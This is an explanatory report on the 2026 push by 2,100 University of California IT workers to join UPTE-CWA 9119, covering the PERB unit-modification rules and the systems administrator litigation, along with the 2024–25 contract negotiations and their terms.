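# The University of California IT Workers' Union of 2026

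## The union, the employer and the labor board

In May 2026 the union University Professional and Technical Employees (UPTE) announced that 2,100 information technology workers at the University of California (UC), a public system of ten campuses, had chosen to join it. UPTE is Local 9119 of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a national union. It already represented more than 6,000 tech workers at UC, according to *They just formed the biggest tech worker union in the US* (Merchant, 2026), and it said the new members would bring the group to 8,400 and make it the largest tech union in the country. A union spokesperson told the Daily Bruin, the student newspaper of UC's Los Angeles campus (UCLA), that the workers wanted higher wages, a lower retirement age, protection against layoffs, and the right to bargain collectively over the use of AI (*IT employees across UC vote to join UPTE-CWA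 9119 union*).

The announcement dates from May 2026, although it is sometimes wrongly dated to June. Max Belasco, a business systems analyst at UCLA's law school and co-chair of UPTE's chapter on that campus, writes in *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* (2026) that the union submitted its paperwork on May 21 to the Public Employment Relations Board (PERB), the state agency that decides who represents public employees. Merchant reported the news in a technology newsletter on May 22. A San Francisco Chronicle story included in the UCLA Faculty Association's *IT workers unionize at UC* (2026), a blog post of Wednesday, May 27, dates the union's statement to "Thursday", which also points to May 21. An undated CWA notice places the vote "earlier this month", and a reprint of it, *University of California Information Technology Workers ‘Go Union,’ Join UPTE-CWA* (2026), is dated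 May 29. Only the later publicity dates from June. Belasco's article was published on June 23 with "just formed" in its headline, and UPTE's June newsletter presented the news afresh as a "historic union election".

### The parties

California's constitution puts UC under a governing board, the Regents. The legislature's stated reason, in Public.Law's *Government Code section 3560*, is to give the academic community freedom of inquiry and "insulation from political influence". The Regents are also the employer under labor law, according to the statutory definitions on Counsel Stack, so a database administrator in Davis and a nurse in San Francisco have the same employer. The union is as large as it is because UC runs hospitals and research centers as well as campuses.

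A group of UC employees founded UPTE in 1990, and its members voted to affiliate with CWA in 1993, according to the union's description of itself in *Protecting lifesaving care for Oakland kids*. CWA has 700,000 members and belongs to the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of unions in the United States. UPTE's president, Dan Russell, works in IT as a business technology support analyst at UC Berkeley.

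Counts of the people UPTE represents vary by date and source. The University of California's *UPTE negotiation updates* gave a total of 18,224 during the contract talks that began in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of University of California healthcare, research employees vote to authorize strike* (2025) put it at nearly 20,000. The union claims more than 23,000 on its recruiting page for IT staff, *Join the TECH UNION at UC*, and the Daily Bruin gives about 26,000. The Daily Bruin's figure covers public higher education across California, so these figures are a poor guide to growth at UC.

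Most of these people do not work in IT. UPTE represents three groups of workers at UC, each with its own contract: health care professionals (HX), research support professionals (RX) and technical employees (TX). The new IT workers seek to join the TX unit. It already includes systems administrators, business technology support analysts, and communication and network technology analysts, but the University of California describes it more broadly, as "a highly diverse unit" of technical staff who support academic and scientific research. The 8,400 people counted in the claim to be the largest tech union may therefore include some whom few would call tech workers.

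The third party is PERB, the state labor board. The state's page, *California Public Employment Relations Board (PERB)*, calls it a quasi-judicial agency, meaning it hears disputes and rules on them much as a court would. By its own count, the eight bargaining laws it administers cover about 2.7 million public employees. According to the statute on Counsel Stack, its powers at UC include deciding which jobs belong together for bargaining and whether a disputed subject is open to negotiation, and supervising secret-ballot elections. UPTE can gather signatures and UC can object, but PERB decides which jobs a union covers if the two disagree.

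### The jobs

The petition covers only certain grades within six groups of job titles. UPTE's *2,100 UC tech workers launch the largest tech organizing drive* lists the titles and grades but describes the work only in general terms, as maintaining the systems behind patient care, supporting research computing and designing learning tools. The last column below therefore gives the usual meaning of each title in the industry, which may differ in detail from UC's job descriptions.

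| Job title | Grades | Usual work |
|---|---|---|
| Application programmer | 1–3 | Writes, tests and maintains software |
| Business systems analyst | 1–3 | Works out what a department needs from its software and turns that into specifications |
| Data systems analyst | 1–2 | Builds the flows of data and the reports that an organization relies on |
| Database administrator | 1–2 | Keeps databases running, secure and backed up |
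| Information systems analyst | 1–3 | Sets up, connects and troubleshoots computer systems |
| Instructional designer | 1–5 | Plans and builds courses and teaching materials, often online |

Unlike the other groups, instructional designers do work that is closer to teaching than to engineering. They are also the only group included up to grade 5. The cutoff is lower for the others, and programmers above grade 3 are not included for now. In *2,100 tech workers vote to join UPTE!*, the union's follow-up to its announcement, Russell and Goldstein write that hundreds of other technical workers also support joining, including people in the remaining grades of these titles.

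The union's recruiting page gives some idea of what the work is like, though the union chose the speakers. Toph McDonald, an information systems analyst at UC Davis, warns that understaffed systems could fail in ways that endanger patients. Kenneth Villalpando, an applications programmer at UC San Diego, came to UC after being laid off elsewhere, then learned that the whole department would close by the summer.

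### Units, representation and membership

American unions usually bargain for a bargaining unit, the set of job titles that one contract covers, rather than for individuals or everyone at an employer. According to *Higher Education Employee Relations Act*, a guide by UC Riverside's human resources office, the titles in a unit must share a sufficient "community of interest", which can mean a similar working environment, occupational category or level of education. People can disagree about which titles meet this test, particularly in IT, where employees with different titles may do nearly the same work.

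Belasco, for example, held a title that UPTE represented in an earlier job at UCLA. On UPTE's recruiting page, Belasco recalls large raises and protection during a reorganization in which unrepresented colleagues had to reapply for their jobs. Belasco then became a business systems analyst, a title outside the unit, and says the work is "no different". This is one worker's account, and Belasco has a stake in the matter, but Berkeley Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that union representation at UC depends on how an employee's job title is classified.

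Employees in a unit can have one union as their exclusive representative. Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 3573* describes one way for a union to gain that status, which is to show majority support and ask the employer to recognize it. PERB may also certify a union after its own proceeding. UPTE has held the status for years, and in a 2025 order PERB classed it as a "recognized" organization, the legal term for a union that the employer has accepted as exclusive representative. In 2026, UPTE wants to add job titles to a unit it already represents, and it must petition PERB to do so unless UC agrees.

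Under exclusive representation, UC must negotiate with the union over pay, hours and other working conditions. It may not bypass the union and make arrangements with employees in the unit, a practice known as direct dealing. The legal term for negotiating is "meet and confer". Under the definition on Counsel Stack, UC and the union must meet at reasonable times, confer in good faith and try to reach agreement, but neither has to accept a proposal or make a concession. If talks fail, a mediator steps in. If mediation also fails, a three-member panel can study the unresolved issues and recommend terms, which become public if the parties still cannot agree.

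In return, Public.Law's *Government Code section 3578* requires the union to represent everyone in the unit "fairly and impartially", including people who never joined. UC Riverside notes that employees may refuse to join a union or to pay its dues. Those who join UPTE pay 1.3% of their wages and can vote in the union's elections, but the same contract covers members and nonmembers.

An IT worker can sign up with UPTE and still have no union representation or contract. According to the recruiting page, signing a membership form does not make anyone represented, because "that only happens when the state board decides". The delay costs workers money because the contract's raises, including one of 5% due in July 2026, reach newcomers only after representation begins and do not apply retroactively.

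The same distinction applies to the figure of 2,100. Russell and Goldstein write of "a majority of 2,100 technical workers", which implies that 2,100 is the size of the whole group. CWA's statement that 2,100 workers "voted overwhelmingly" to join is less exact and sounds like a count of supporters. If PERB adds the titles, UPTE will represent everyone in the group, including those who did not want the union.

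### Why state law governs

Most accounts of organizing in the tech industry concern private companies, where federal law applies. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces that law. Its *Jurisdictional Standards* exclude federal, state and local governments, including public schools, but cover private universities with at least $1 million in annual business. A programmer at Stanford who wants a union therefore deals with the NLRB, while one doing the same work at UC Berkeley deals with California's Public Employment Relations Board (PERB).

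The state law is the Higher Education Employer-Employee Relations Act (HEERA). The legislature passed it in 1978 and it took effect in 1979, according to the California Faculty Association's *Faculty Rights Tip*. Other public school employees in the state already had collective bargaining, and the legislature wanted to extend it to UC and the California State University, a separate public system. HEERA resembles the federal act but has rules made for universities. PERB drew up the first bargaining units at UC soon after the law took effect and held elections in them.

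HEERA excludes managers with significant responsibility for policy, as well as confidential employees, whose work gives them access to management's bargaining positions. Supervisors have some rights to representation but cannot bargain collectively over their terms of employment. The law also excludes people whose main place of work is a site outside California with 100 or fewer employees, which could conceivably affect IT staff who work remotely from another state.

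### What the announcement leaves open

UPTE's statements differ on whether the 2,100 workers are legally represented yet. Its June newsletter calls the six groups "newly represented", while Russell and Goldstein write of what will follow "once the state labor board recognizes these UPTE members". In May, UC considered the matter still pending. Heather Hansen, a spokesperson for UC's central office, told the Daily Bruin that UC had received the filings and that PERB was reviewing which bargaining unit the employees would enter and a possible overlap between unions in representing them.

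Whether UPTE now has the largest tech union in the United States depends on what counts as a tech union and who is in the TX unit. Belasco qualifies the claim with "to our knowledge," but the headline and much of the publicity omit this caveat.

UPTE says the workers will have a formal right to bargain over working conditions, "including how UC deploys AI tools". HEERA defines the scope of bargaining more precisely. In the text on Counsel Stack, it excludes from bargaining at UC the "merits, necessity, or organization" of any service or program established by the Regents or state law, except for the terms of employment of the people affected. An AI system that takes over part of an analyst's job could count either as a program whose merits are for UC to judge or as a change in someone's working conditions.

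## 1994 to 2020: how the first IT jobs joined the union

The TX unit began as a research support unit and also covers Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. According to PERB (2019), UPTE became its certified representative on December 1, 1994. Some of its members evidently worked with computers, since UC later argued that systems administrators did "much more sophisticated work with computers" than the unit's existing members.

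Programmer analysts, a very broad class of IT employees, had no union. UC split that class into smaller titles. A state regulation lets a union add a small group to its unit without proof that the group wants to join, and UPTE used it to bring in two groups of IT workers. UC accepted the first, business technical support analysts, but fought for three and a half years to keep out the second, systems administrators.

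### Career Tracks

In 2009 UC began revising the job classifications of its unrepresented staff in a project called Career Tracks. UC Davis' *Career Tracks Project* gives the aim as aligning jobs with their counterparts in the labor market and supporting possible career paths. UC divided the work of programmer analysts into 22 job functions, according to the California Court of Appeal's *Regents of the Univ. of Cal. v. Pub. Emp't Relations Bd* (2020). One of these, systems and infrastructure administration, included the new title of systems administrator. In UPTE's *Facing UC's union-busting tactics, SysAdmins fight back with solidarity and worker power*, Gabe Castillo, a systems administrator at UC San Diego's Scripps Institution of Oceanography, describes much of the job as server support.

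UC also sorted jobs into three categories: operational and technical, professional, and supervisory and management. It put systems administrators in the professional category, for jobs that require theoretical and conceptual knowledge of a specialty. UC later relied on that classification when it tried to keep them out of a unit of technical employees.

Career Tracks covered only staff without a union, so no one lost union representation. It replaced one large unrepresented group with many smaller ones, which are easier to add to a bargaining unit. In a 2017 request for court review, the University of California warned of a "strong possibility" that UPTE or another union would try to add more employees as they moved into narrower classifications.

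### The ten percent rule

PERB's Regulation 32781, in the *California Code of Regulations*, requires a union that petitions to add titles to show majority support among the people in those titles if they would increase the unit by 10% or more. PERB measures the increase against the existing unit, so in a unit of 4,000 the requirement starts at 400 added people. The 2026 petition, which covers 2,100 people, is far above the threshold.

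The 10% threshold goes back to a 1989 case in which a union wanted to add about 2,000 state employees to a unit of about 9,000, an increase of 22%. PERB could then decide case by case whether to require proof, and it required proof in this case because so many additional employees would substantially change the unit. In 2006, PERB fixed the threshold at 10%.

PERB (2010) explains this history in a decision on an earlier dispute with UC over 163 case managers, hospital employees who planned patients' discharge and checked the records that insurers require. UPTE wanted to add them to its health care unit of about 4,000, an increase of about 4%. UC argued that PERB could still demand proof of support for additions below 10%, but PERB held that it could not. It reasoned that only a large addition casts doubt on whether the union still has a majority in the enlarged unit.

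The arithmetic partly supports PERB. A union backed by 55% of its existing unit would keep its majority after an addition of just under 10%, even if every newcomer opposed it. A union with weaker support could lose its majority, but the same rule applies. A majority in the enlarged unit also does not show that the newcomers want to be there.

The rule has an exception when another union has asked to represent the same job titles. The petitioning union then needs support from at least 30% of the people in those titles, however few they are. In April 2025, PERB upheld the dismissal of UPTE petitions on this ground, after the United Auto Workers sought overlapping titles. The law firm LCW summarizes the case in *PERB allows union to pursue unit modification petition*.

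### The petitions of 2016

UPTE first petitioned to add business technical support analysts. They train and advise users, troubleshoot hardware, software and networks, and recommend new equipment, according to the University of California's *Business Technical Support Analyst 2-3 TX*. The group came to less than 10% of the unit, so PERB required no proof of support. PERB granted the petition, and UC does not appear to have challenged the decision, as the California Court of Appeal notes.

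On December 22, 2016, shortly after that success, UPTE filed a second petition, for systems administrators in grades 1 to 3. The union and UC had slightly different figures, but both put the increase below 10% on the day of filing.

| Basis of the count | TX unit | Systems administrators | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPTE's petition | about 3,900 | about 290 | 7.4% |
| UC's figures for the filing date | 4,059 | 325 | 8.0% |
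| UC's figures, plus the people it still expected to reclassify | 4,059 | 497–515 | 12.2–12.7% |

The difference between the last two rows became a main point of dispute. Twelve UC locations had introduced the new titles for their IT staff, but five had not. UC expected to reclassify another 172 to 190 people at those five. If the filing-date count had included 81 more systems administrators, UPTE would have needed proof of majority support.

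### UC's objections and PERB's answers

At first UC accepted that the petition fell below the threshold but asked PERB to require proof of support anyway. Later it also disputed the count, arguing that people at the remaining locations already did systems administrators' work under their old titles. The office of PERB's general counsel granted the petition on May 23, 2017, and the board rejected UC's appeal on September 29 in Order Ad-453-H.

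On the count, PERB answered that UC could not use the additional people to delay or defeat the petition because it had been unable to supply a complete and accurate list of them. The rule is sensible where the employer controls the job titles. UC had told PERB that it had prioritized the remaining locations since UPTE filed, so UC could have raised the number itself if PERB had used a later count.

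But UC was right that more people would follow. Between July 2020 and October 2022, UC moved programmer analysts at UCLA into the systems administrator titles, according to UPTE's *Settlement Agreement* with UC, which resolved a related dispute over raises. The change of title brought them into the unit, and no one had counted them in 2016.

UC also accused UPTE of splitting its petitions to stay under the limit. PERB replied that neither the union's motive nor its decision to add groups at different times mattered under the regulation. PERB's answer follows from the text, but UC had found a real gap in the regulation. Because each addition enlarges the unit against which PERB measures the next one, a union could in theory double a unit with eight successive petitions of just under 10% each, without a signature from any of the employees it added.

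UC also objected that systems administrators had no community of interest with the rest of the unit. It described the existing members' work as "routine, general, and standard" and systems administrators' work as professional. PERB's regional attorney found that both groups had similar computer duties, worked in the same departments and sometimes had the same supervisors, and the board agreed.

PERB also rejected the professional label. Under HEERA, professional jobs require advanced knowledge usually gained through long, specialized study, and PERB found that systems administrators didn't need an advanced degree. UC's category for the jobs under Career Tracks did not settle the legal question.

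### Employee choice

UC's most serious objection was that the systems administrators had never chosen the union. HEERA gives employees the right to join a union of their choosing and the right to refuse. UC pointed out that for more than forty years the federal NLRB had required an election before adding a group to an existing unit, in all but the narrowest circumstances.

PERB agreed that employee choice was "a bedrock principle of HEERA". But it held that the law does not require an election when a unit changes, and that its own regulation left it no discretion to demand proof. In the case managers' dispute of 2010, it had explained more fully that the legislature wanted to avoid a proliferation of bargaining units and ranked that aim above free choice, so employees can choose a union but not the unit their title belongs to.

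This does not fully answer UC's point. UPTE already represented the TX unit, so when PERB put the systems administrators in that unit, it also chose their union. Requiring proof of support would not in itself have created another small unit, because the systems administrators would have stayed unrepresented if UPTE had failed to show a majority.

The case managers are a real example of this harm. Board member McKeag dissented in 2010 because the record showed that they were content without a union and, if they had to have one, would have preferred the California Nurses Association. McKeag thought the regulation did not address additions below 10%, so PERB could ask for proof where there was a legitimate doubt.

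There is less evidence that the systems administrators felt the same way. In its request for court review, the University of California mentioned no systems administrators who opposed UPTE. Castillo recalls that many colleagues were unsure whether the change would happen and decided to "wait and see". UC also had its own interest in the outcome, because it would have to bargain with anyone who joined.

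Still, UC's request for proof of majority support among some 325 people was modest. UPTE says it has since collected such proof in a group of 2,100. PERB's reading of its regulation was reasonable, but the regulation gives people in a small group less say than people in a large one, regardless of what either group wants.

### From the refusal to bargain to the Court of Appeal

Under HEERA, a court can review a decision about a bargaining unit only if PERB joins the request because the case has special importance, or if the issue arises as a defense to an unfair practice complaint. On October 19, 2017, UC asked PERB to join, while acknowledging that, by its own count, PERB had agreed to only three of almost thirty such requests. PERB declined on February 27, 2018.

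UC's remaining option was what labor lawyers call a technical refusal to bargain, in which an employer refuses to negotiate so that a court can hear the underlying dispute. On August 17, 2018, Peter Chester, UC's executive director for labor relations, announced that UC would not recognize UPTE as the systems administrators' representative or bargain over their terms of employment. UPTE filed a charge in January 2019. Because UC admitted the refusal, the board took up the case itself, without the usual hearing before an administrative law judge.

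In Decision 2646-H, issued on June 3, 2019, PERB found that UC had violated HEERA. It ordered UC to recognize UPTE, bargain on request and post a notice to employees. It called the violation "anything but technical" and warned that such conduct could contaminate the whole relationship between the parties.

PERB nevertheless denied UPTE's request for attorneys' fees and other compensation, because the law gave UC no other way to get to court once PERB had declined to join. PERB also held that the record did not show that UC had refused for frivolous reasons or to delay or stifle organizing, though UPTE has called UC's conduct "union-busting".

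UC then petitioned the California Court of Appeal, which ruled against it on June 25, 2020. According to the law firm LCW's *Advanced Degree Not Required To Qualify As Professional Employee Under HEERA*, the court agreed that PERB should count systems administrators as of the filing date and found substantial evidence of a community of interest, including similar skills and duties in the job descriptions. Neither the systems administrator jobs nor the unit's other jobs required a bachelor's degree.

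LCW's account is inconsistent about whether a professional employee under HEERA needs an advanced degree. According to the headline, no such degree is needed, but in the text LCW writes that the court held the opposite. The headline fits better with LCW's report that the court accepted UC's argument that the definition requires no specific degree. That argument did not help UC, because UC had not identified any advanced knowledge that systems administrators used in their work.

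On proof of support, the court applied a deferential standard and held that PERB's reading of its regulation was not clearly erroneous and did not violate HEERA. The court left the ten percent rule in force without endorsing it as the best way to protect employee choice. PERB has amended the regulation many times and could still change the rule.

### The delayed raises

The systems administrators did not immediately get the raises in UPTE's contract after the ruling. Castillo recalls that many still had not received them after PERB made their place in the unit official. UPTE had filed a separate case against UC in July 2017 over alleged retaliation and unilateral changes to working conditions. In November 2021, the union asked to add the missing raises to that case.

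The two sides eventually settled. The agreement provided for seven pay increases, dating from June 2019 to July 2022 and totaling 20.5%, or about 22.4% with compounding. UC could subtract up to five percentage points for merit raises that an employee had received since May 2017. It also agreed to provide back pay from June 2019, with 6% interest, but admitted no wrongdoing.

Pay scales took longer still. In May 2024, UC and the union reached a tentative agreement on them and on paid time off, according to UPTE's *UC Systems Administrators have reached a tentative agreement!*. That was seven years after PERB's general counsel's office granted the petition. Dozens of systems administrators were still earning less than the lowest step on the new scale.

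Workers who join later may face similar talks. Even with a contract in place, UC and the union may still need to negotiate details such as where new titles fall on the salary scale, according to the University of California's *Frequently asked questions about union representation at UC*.

### Similar jobs on both sides of the line

The 2017 order covered only systems administrators up to grade 3, who were part of one of the 22 functions into which UC had divided the programmer analysts' work. Employees promoted to grade 4 left the unit, and the settlement includes a provision on back pay for people who had left in this way. Other IT jobs also stayed outside the unit. UCSF's *Career Tracks*, a list of standards for unrepresented jobs, includes audiovisual IT engineers and programmers of geographic information systems.

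As a result, people who had once shared the title of programmer analyst could end up with different terms of employment. For example, UPTE says systems administrators hired after July 2013 can reach the highest age factor in their pension formula at 60, five years earlier than nonunion IT workers.

The order of UPTE's petitions and the size of each group shaped the unit's boundary at least as much as differences in the work did. This helps explain how Belasco could later leave the unit by changing titles while doing much the same job. The boundary has since moved, and UPTE now lists the higher grades of business systems analyst and data systems analyst as represented. PERB's finding that similar computer work helped create a community of interest also gave the union an argument for adding the titles that remained outside.

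## 2024 and 2025: the contract the new members wanted

UPTE's contract for the TX unit expired on October 31, 2024. The union and UC negotiated its replacement from June 2024 to November 2025, along with new contracts for the health care and research units. The new contract became UPTE's main argument for joining. Anna Wilcox, an applications programmer at UC Berkeley who had a second job to pay for family health care, told UPTE that the contract's raises, premium caps and layoff protections would mean "I could have a life outside of work again."

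### The opening positions

UPTE (2024) began by proposing large annual raises for the technical unit, a minimum wage of $25 an hour, a shorter workweek, a right to remote work and tighter limits on subcontracting. UC would also have to offer another position to anyone it meant to lay off. The union also proposed adding job titles to the unit and a clause about workers being replaced by machines or AI.

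UC offered general raises of 5% in July 2025 and 3% in each of the next two years, plus step increases, which move an employee up one rung of a pay scale and are worth about 2% each. Average pay for technical staff would rise about 23%, from $73,000 to $90,000, by 2027, according to the University of California's *UC offers historic wage increases to UPTE-represented employees*. The University of California's later *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives a lower estimate for the same general raises, totaling 16%, with median pay for the unit's IT staff rising from $41.77 an hour to $48.41. Russell called the first offer "actually a real wage cut" after inflation, in a statement in Becker's Hospital Review's *U of California offers wage increases to 7,000+ healthcare employees*.

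UC valued its offer at $364 million in wages and associated benefits over three years, and UPTE's pay proposal at more than $1 billion in base salaries alone, according to a later edition of the university's *Fact Sheet*. By UC's account, the union wanted a 5% raise backdated to July 2023 and another 25% over three years.

On December 11, 2024, after about 24 sessions, UPTE declared an impasse with 50 issues unresolved. UC complained that the union had skipped the final session and not responded to UC's offers. UPTE accused UC of bad faith, including refusing to bargain over pay scales for job titles recently added to the union. UC disputed the charges.

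### The fact-finding report

After three days of mediation failed, the dispute went to a three-member panel. Arbitrator JC Gonzalez served as the neutral chair, alongside a UC official and UPTE's general counsel. The panel held hearings on the 37 remaining issues on March 24–26 and April 4, 2025. Its recommendations, published in PERB's *Findings Report and Advisory Recommendations* (2025) and dated July 6, were not binding on either side. Only two of the three members supported each recommendation.

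On pay, the panel looked at raises elsewhere at UC and at Kaiser Permanente, a large California health care provider. It recommended general raises of 5%, 4% and 4% over three years. It also accepted UPTE's proposal to give technical and research staff a step increase every year instead of every other year, but rejected the union's request for extra raises for particular titles.

UC wanted to abolish a $25 cap on increases in employees' monthly health insurance premiums and give lower-paid staff a fixed credit instead. UPTE wanted to freeze premiums. The panel rejected both proposals. It warned that under UC's plan employees could face "unbounded financial liability", and recommended keeping the cap with 2024 rates as the new baseline.

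On layoffs, UPTE asked for 60 days' notice, better chances of reemployment and "bumping" rights, which let a senior employee take the job of a junior one. It argued that they would prevent arbitrary job losses and preserve institutional knowledge. UC proposed that laid-off employees choose between severance pay and priority for future openings. The panel supported 60 days' notice and the choice UC proposed, but otherwise left the layoff article unchanged "in deference to the University's right to manage its workforce".

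The panel also considered what should happen when PERB adds titles to a unit, an issue that had caused resentment after the systems administrators' long wait for raises. UPTE proposed that if talks over the new titles produced no agreement after ten meetings or 120 days, an arbitrator could set the terms or the union could strike. UC proposed to place the titles in the unit and begin talks within 90 days, and to give the added employees an interim raise of 2%. The panel preferred UC's proposal because no comparable contract at UC had a mechanism like the union's.

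University of California officials later called the report a victory, counting 15 of the 37 issues for UC and three for UPTE. The report's headings mark 12 for UC, and UPTE had submitted no counterproposal on five of those. But the union also lost many of the issues on which the panel kept the existing language, including its request for seven extra holidays. The report favored UC overall, though UC's tally exaggerates the margin.

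### From the final offer to the settlement

In July 2025, UC increased its offer to raises of 5%, 4% and 3% over three years. UPTE rejected it. In *UPTE Rejects UC's Proposal for Increased Wages, Medical Insurance Premium Discounts*, UC complained that the union had not answered its economic proposals since September 2024. In September 2025, UC presented what it called its last, best and final offer, which added a fourth year with a 3% raise.

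UC argued that it "cannot offer higher wages" because federal funding was uncertain. Its *FAQs about UC’s Last, Best & Final Offer To UPTE* mention suspended research funding at UCLA and more than $17 billion a year in federal support for the whole system. UC's health centers had only just broken even after several years of losses.

UPTE replied in *Three things to know about “UC’s Last, Best, and Final Offer”* that UC had $26 billion in liquid capital and $41 billion in endowments. It added that some of its proposals would save money. For example, offering vacant jobs to qualified people facing layoff would spare UC a search for new staff, and UC had already agreed to do so for two other unions. Neither side's figures establish what UC could afford, because donors often restrict the use of endowment money and UC's $17 billion figure was its total federal support, only part of which it was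 likely to lose.

The University of California and UPTE also disagreed about whether the offer limited health costs. UC's *UPTE Last, Best & Final Offer Fact Sheet* (2025) advertises "permanent caps", while UPTE warned of unlimited increases. The terms in the fact sheet favor the union's reading, because they consist of monthly credits of $75 to $125 for lower-paid staff, which reduce a premium without limiting how fast it can grow.

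By then UPTE had struck four times in the 2024–25 academic year, once at UC San Francisco and three times across the system (Murphy 2025, *UPTE-CWA 9119, CNA ratify new UC contracts, secure benefits after negotiations*). Three of the strikes were joint actions with Local 3299 of the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), which represents more than 37,000 service and patient care workers at UC. Most dining halls in UCLA's residential area closed during them. The strikes lasted seven days in all, according to UPTE's *Tentative agreement on UC contract reached*.

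UPTE and AFSCME planned another strike for November 17 and 18, 2025. UC warned that it would put the university in a "financially precarious position". The talks with UPTE broke down after three weeks of mediation. The union then went back to the mediator, and the two sides announced an agreement on November 8. UPTE canceled its part in the strike, according to *After more than a year, UC reaches contract with UPTE-CWA 9119* (Velasco, 2025). The Santa Barbara Independent reported that AFSCME, still without a contract, went ahead with the strike.

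The table compares the panel's recommendations and UC's final offer with the contract.

| Subject | Panel, July 2025 | UC's final offer, September 2025 | Contract, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General raises | 5%, 4%, 4% | 5%, 4%, 3%, 3% | 5%, 5%, 4%, 4% |
| Steps for technical staff | Every year | 2025, 2026 and 2028 | Every year |
| Health premiums | Increases of up to $25 a month over 2024 | Monthly credits for lower-paid staff | At most $64 over 2024 rates in 2026 on two plans, then annual caps |
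| Layoffs | 60 days' notice; severance or rehire rights | Severance or rehire rights | Offer of open positions first; rehire rights at all campuses |

For an employee who moves up a step at every opportunity, the general raises and steps in UC's final offer compound to about 23% over four years. Those in the contract compound to about 29%, not counting an additional raise of at least 1% for every title outside Berkeley Lab. UPTE therefore gained considerably more than UC had said two months earlier that it could pay, and more than the panel had recommended.

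Members ratified the contract with 98% of nearly 12,000 votes between November 13 and 20. The World Socialist Web Site's *Vote NO on UPTE’s sellout contract! For rank-and-file control of the struggle!* (2025) urged them to reject it, objecting that it has no cost-of-living adjustment. The raises are indeed fixed percentages, so high inflation would erode them.

UC has defended the settlement. In a joint statement with UPTE, it credited "constructive dialogue" and said the two sides had found common ground while "maintaining financial responsibility in uncertain times". In a Spanish-language fact sheet on its continuing talks with AFSCME, the University of California (2026) called its contracts with UPTE and the nurses fair.

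The contract runs through 2028. The University of California's *RX — Research Support Professionals* gives the end date of the research unit's contract as September 30, 2028, and describes the updated articles as "forthcoming". The university's *TX — Technical* lists only the articles of the 2019–2024 contract. The main guide to the new terms is therefore the summary in UPTE's *Learn more about our contract with the University of California*, which lists what the union won and omits what it failed to win.

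### The terms for IT staff

Each January, employees move up a pay step worth at least 2%. Those already on the top step instead receive a 2% lump sum, which counts toward their pension but does not raise their base pay. Each July, employees also get a general raise of 5% in 2026 and 4% in both 2027 and 2028.

**Health premiums.** The contract holds most 2026 premiums for UC's Blue & Gold plan, and some for Kaiser, at their 2024 level. UPTE says its members save up to $230 a month on these two plans compared with nonunion employees. The union expects no change for people on other plans. The caps don't limit a patient's share of medical bills. Bonnie Ankle, an instructional designer at UC San Francisco, supports the union in the hope of "a cap on the cost of my healthcare", but part of Ankle's complaint is having to pay 20% of each bill after the deductible.

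New members whom UC hired after July 2013 would move to the more favorable pension formula that the systems administrators have. Because the pension depends on an employee's best 36 consecutive months of pay, the contract's raises would increase it too. UPTE warns that some people would return to the old formula and to nonunion health premiums, apparently if they leave the unit. A promotion out of the unit could therefore be worth less than the new salary suggests.

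**Remote work.** UC must give at least 30 days' notice before it changes a remote or hybrid schedule. UPTE had asked for 60 days' notice, a right to two remote days a week and repayment of home internet costs. UC had proposed the 30-day period during fact-finding, and UPTE's summary of the contract lists no right to work remotely. UPTE also cites UC San Diego's student health service, where staff organized and kept two remote days a week after management ordered a full return to the office. The contract does not guarantee those days elsewhere.

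**Contracting out.** In an undated version of the subcontracting article, UC agrees, with exceptions, not to contract out services if that would lead to layoffs of career employees who have completed probation. UC must discuss the effects with the union on request, but can go ahead before those talks conclude. UPTE makes a broader claim to recruits, that "UC can't replace employees with contractors". UPTE entered the 2024 talks hoping to strengthen the article and bring subcontracted jobs back to UC, but its summary lists neither among its gains.

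UC needs just cause, meaning a fair reason, to discipline or dismiss an employee, and the union can contest its decision. Luis Baquera, a systems administrator at UC Riverside, credits UPTE with saving a job that would otherwise have gone "without recourse". UPTE's list of gains in 2025 doesn't include this protection or the limits on contracting out, so both probably come from earlier contracts.

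The new contract also requires UC to answer a reclassification request within 90 days and lets employees appeal to a panel from outside their department. This could matter to IT workers whose duties exceed their grade. The contract protects vacation accrual for people who joined UPTE before November 2025. Those who join later have less certainty, though UPTE says UC has promised not to change their accrual unless the two sides bargain a change for a particular job title.

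### The layoff article, step by step

The University of California's *Article 16 Layoff and Reduction in Time* gives a detailed version of the layoff rules for UPTE's research unit. It dates from 2013 to 2017, and some details have changed since. The process begins with management, which has the "sole right" to determine when layoffs occur, which jobs they affect and which layoff unit, such as a department, they fall in. It may cite budget cuts, lack of work or a reorganization. The union can hold UC to the procedure but cannot veto the layoffs.

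UC must then look for an alternative. Under the older article, UC "may" reassign an employee to another suitable position. The 2025 contract guarantees a process that includes an offer of open positions. This is the most important change to the article, and UPTE won it even though the panel had not recommended it. Its value depends on vacancies the employee qualifies for, and these may be few during a hiring freeze.

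UC lays off the employees with the least seniority first. It measures seniority in full-time-equivalent months of service since any break in employment, and compares only people with the same job classification in the same layoff unit. A department's only database administrator therefore gets no protection from seniority. UC may keep a junior employee who has special skills that the department needs and others in the group lack, provided it explains this to the union in writing. Managers of specialized IT work could have many reasons to use this exception.

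The older article requires 60 days' notice of an indefinite layoff, "if feasible", and allows UC to replace up to 30 of those days with pay. Employees then have 14 days to choose between two packages:

- **Full severance:** one week's pay for each year of service, up to 16 weeks, with no right to return.
- **Reduced severance with recall and rehire rights:** nothing for people with less than five years of service, four weeks' pay from five years and eight weeks' pay from 13 years.

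An analyst with seven years at UC could take seven weeks' pay and give up any claim on future jobs there, or take four weeks' pay and keep that claim. Anyone who misses the deadline gets the reduced package.

Notice and severance are the least certain parts of the current article, and the union's summary mentions neither. The panel recommended lengthening notice to 60 days, which suggests that the expired contract provided less. In 2025, UC spoke of restoring the choice between severance and rehire rights, while UPTE wanted employees to have both.

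Recall is the right to return to the same job title in the same department, in order of seniority, when UC decides to fill a vacancy there. For technical staff it lasts three years, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Layoff Options Breakdown for TX Employees*, which predates the new contract. Preferential rehire covers other vacancies in the bargaining unit. It lasts one year for people with less than five years of seniority, two years for those with five to ten, and three years for those with ten or more. UPTE advertises "up to 3 years of rehire rights", but a recent hire gets only one year of preferential rehire.

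Preferential rehire does not guarantee a job either. Under the older article, the vacancy must be at the same or a lower salary level, and the employee must apply on time and be fully qualified. The preference ends if the employee accepts any career position at UC or turns down two comparable offers. The 2025 contract extends the preference from the employee's own campus to all campuses, which helps those who can move or work remotely. UCLA's layoffs in June 2026 tested these protections.

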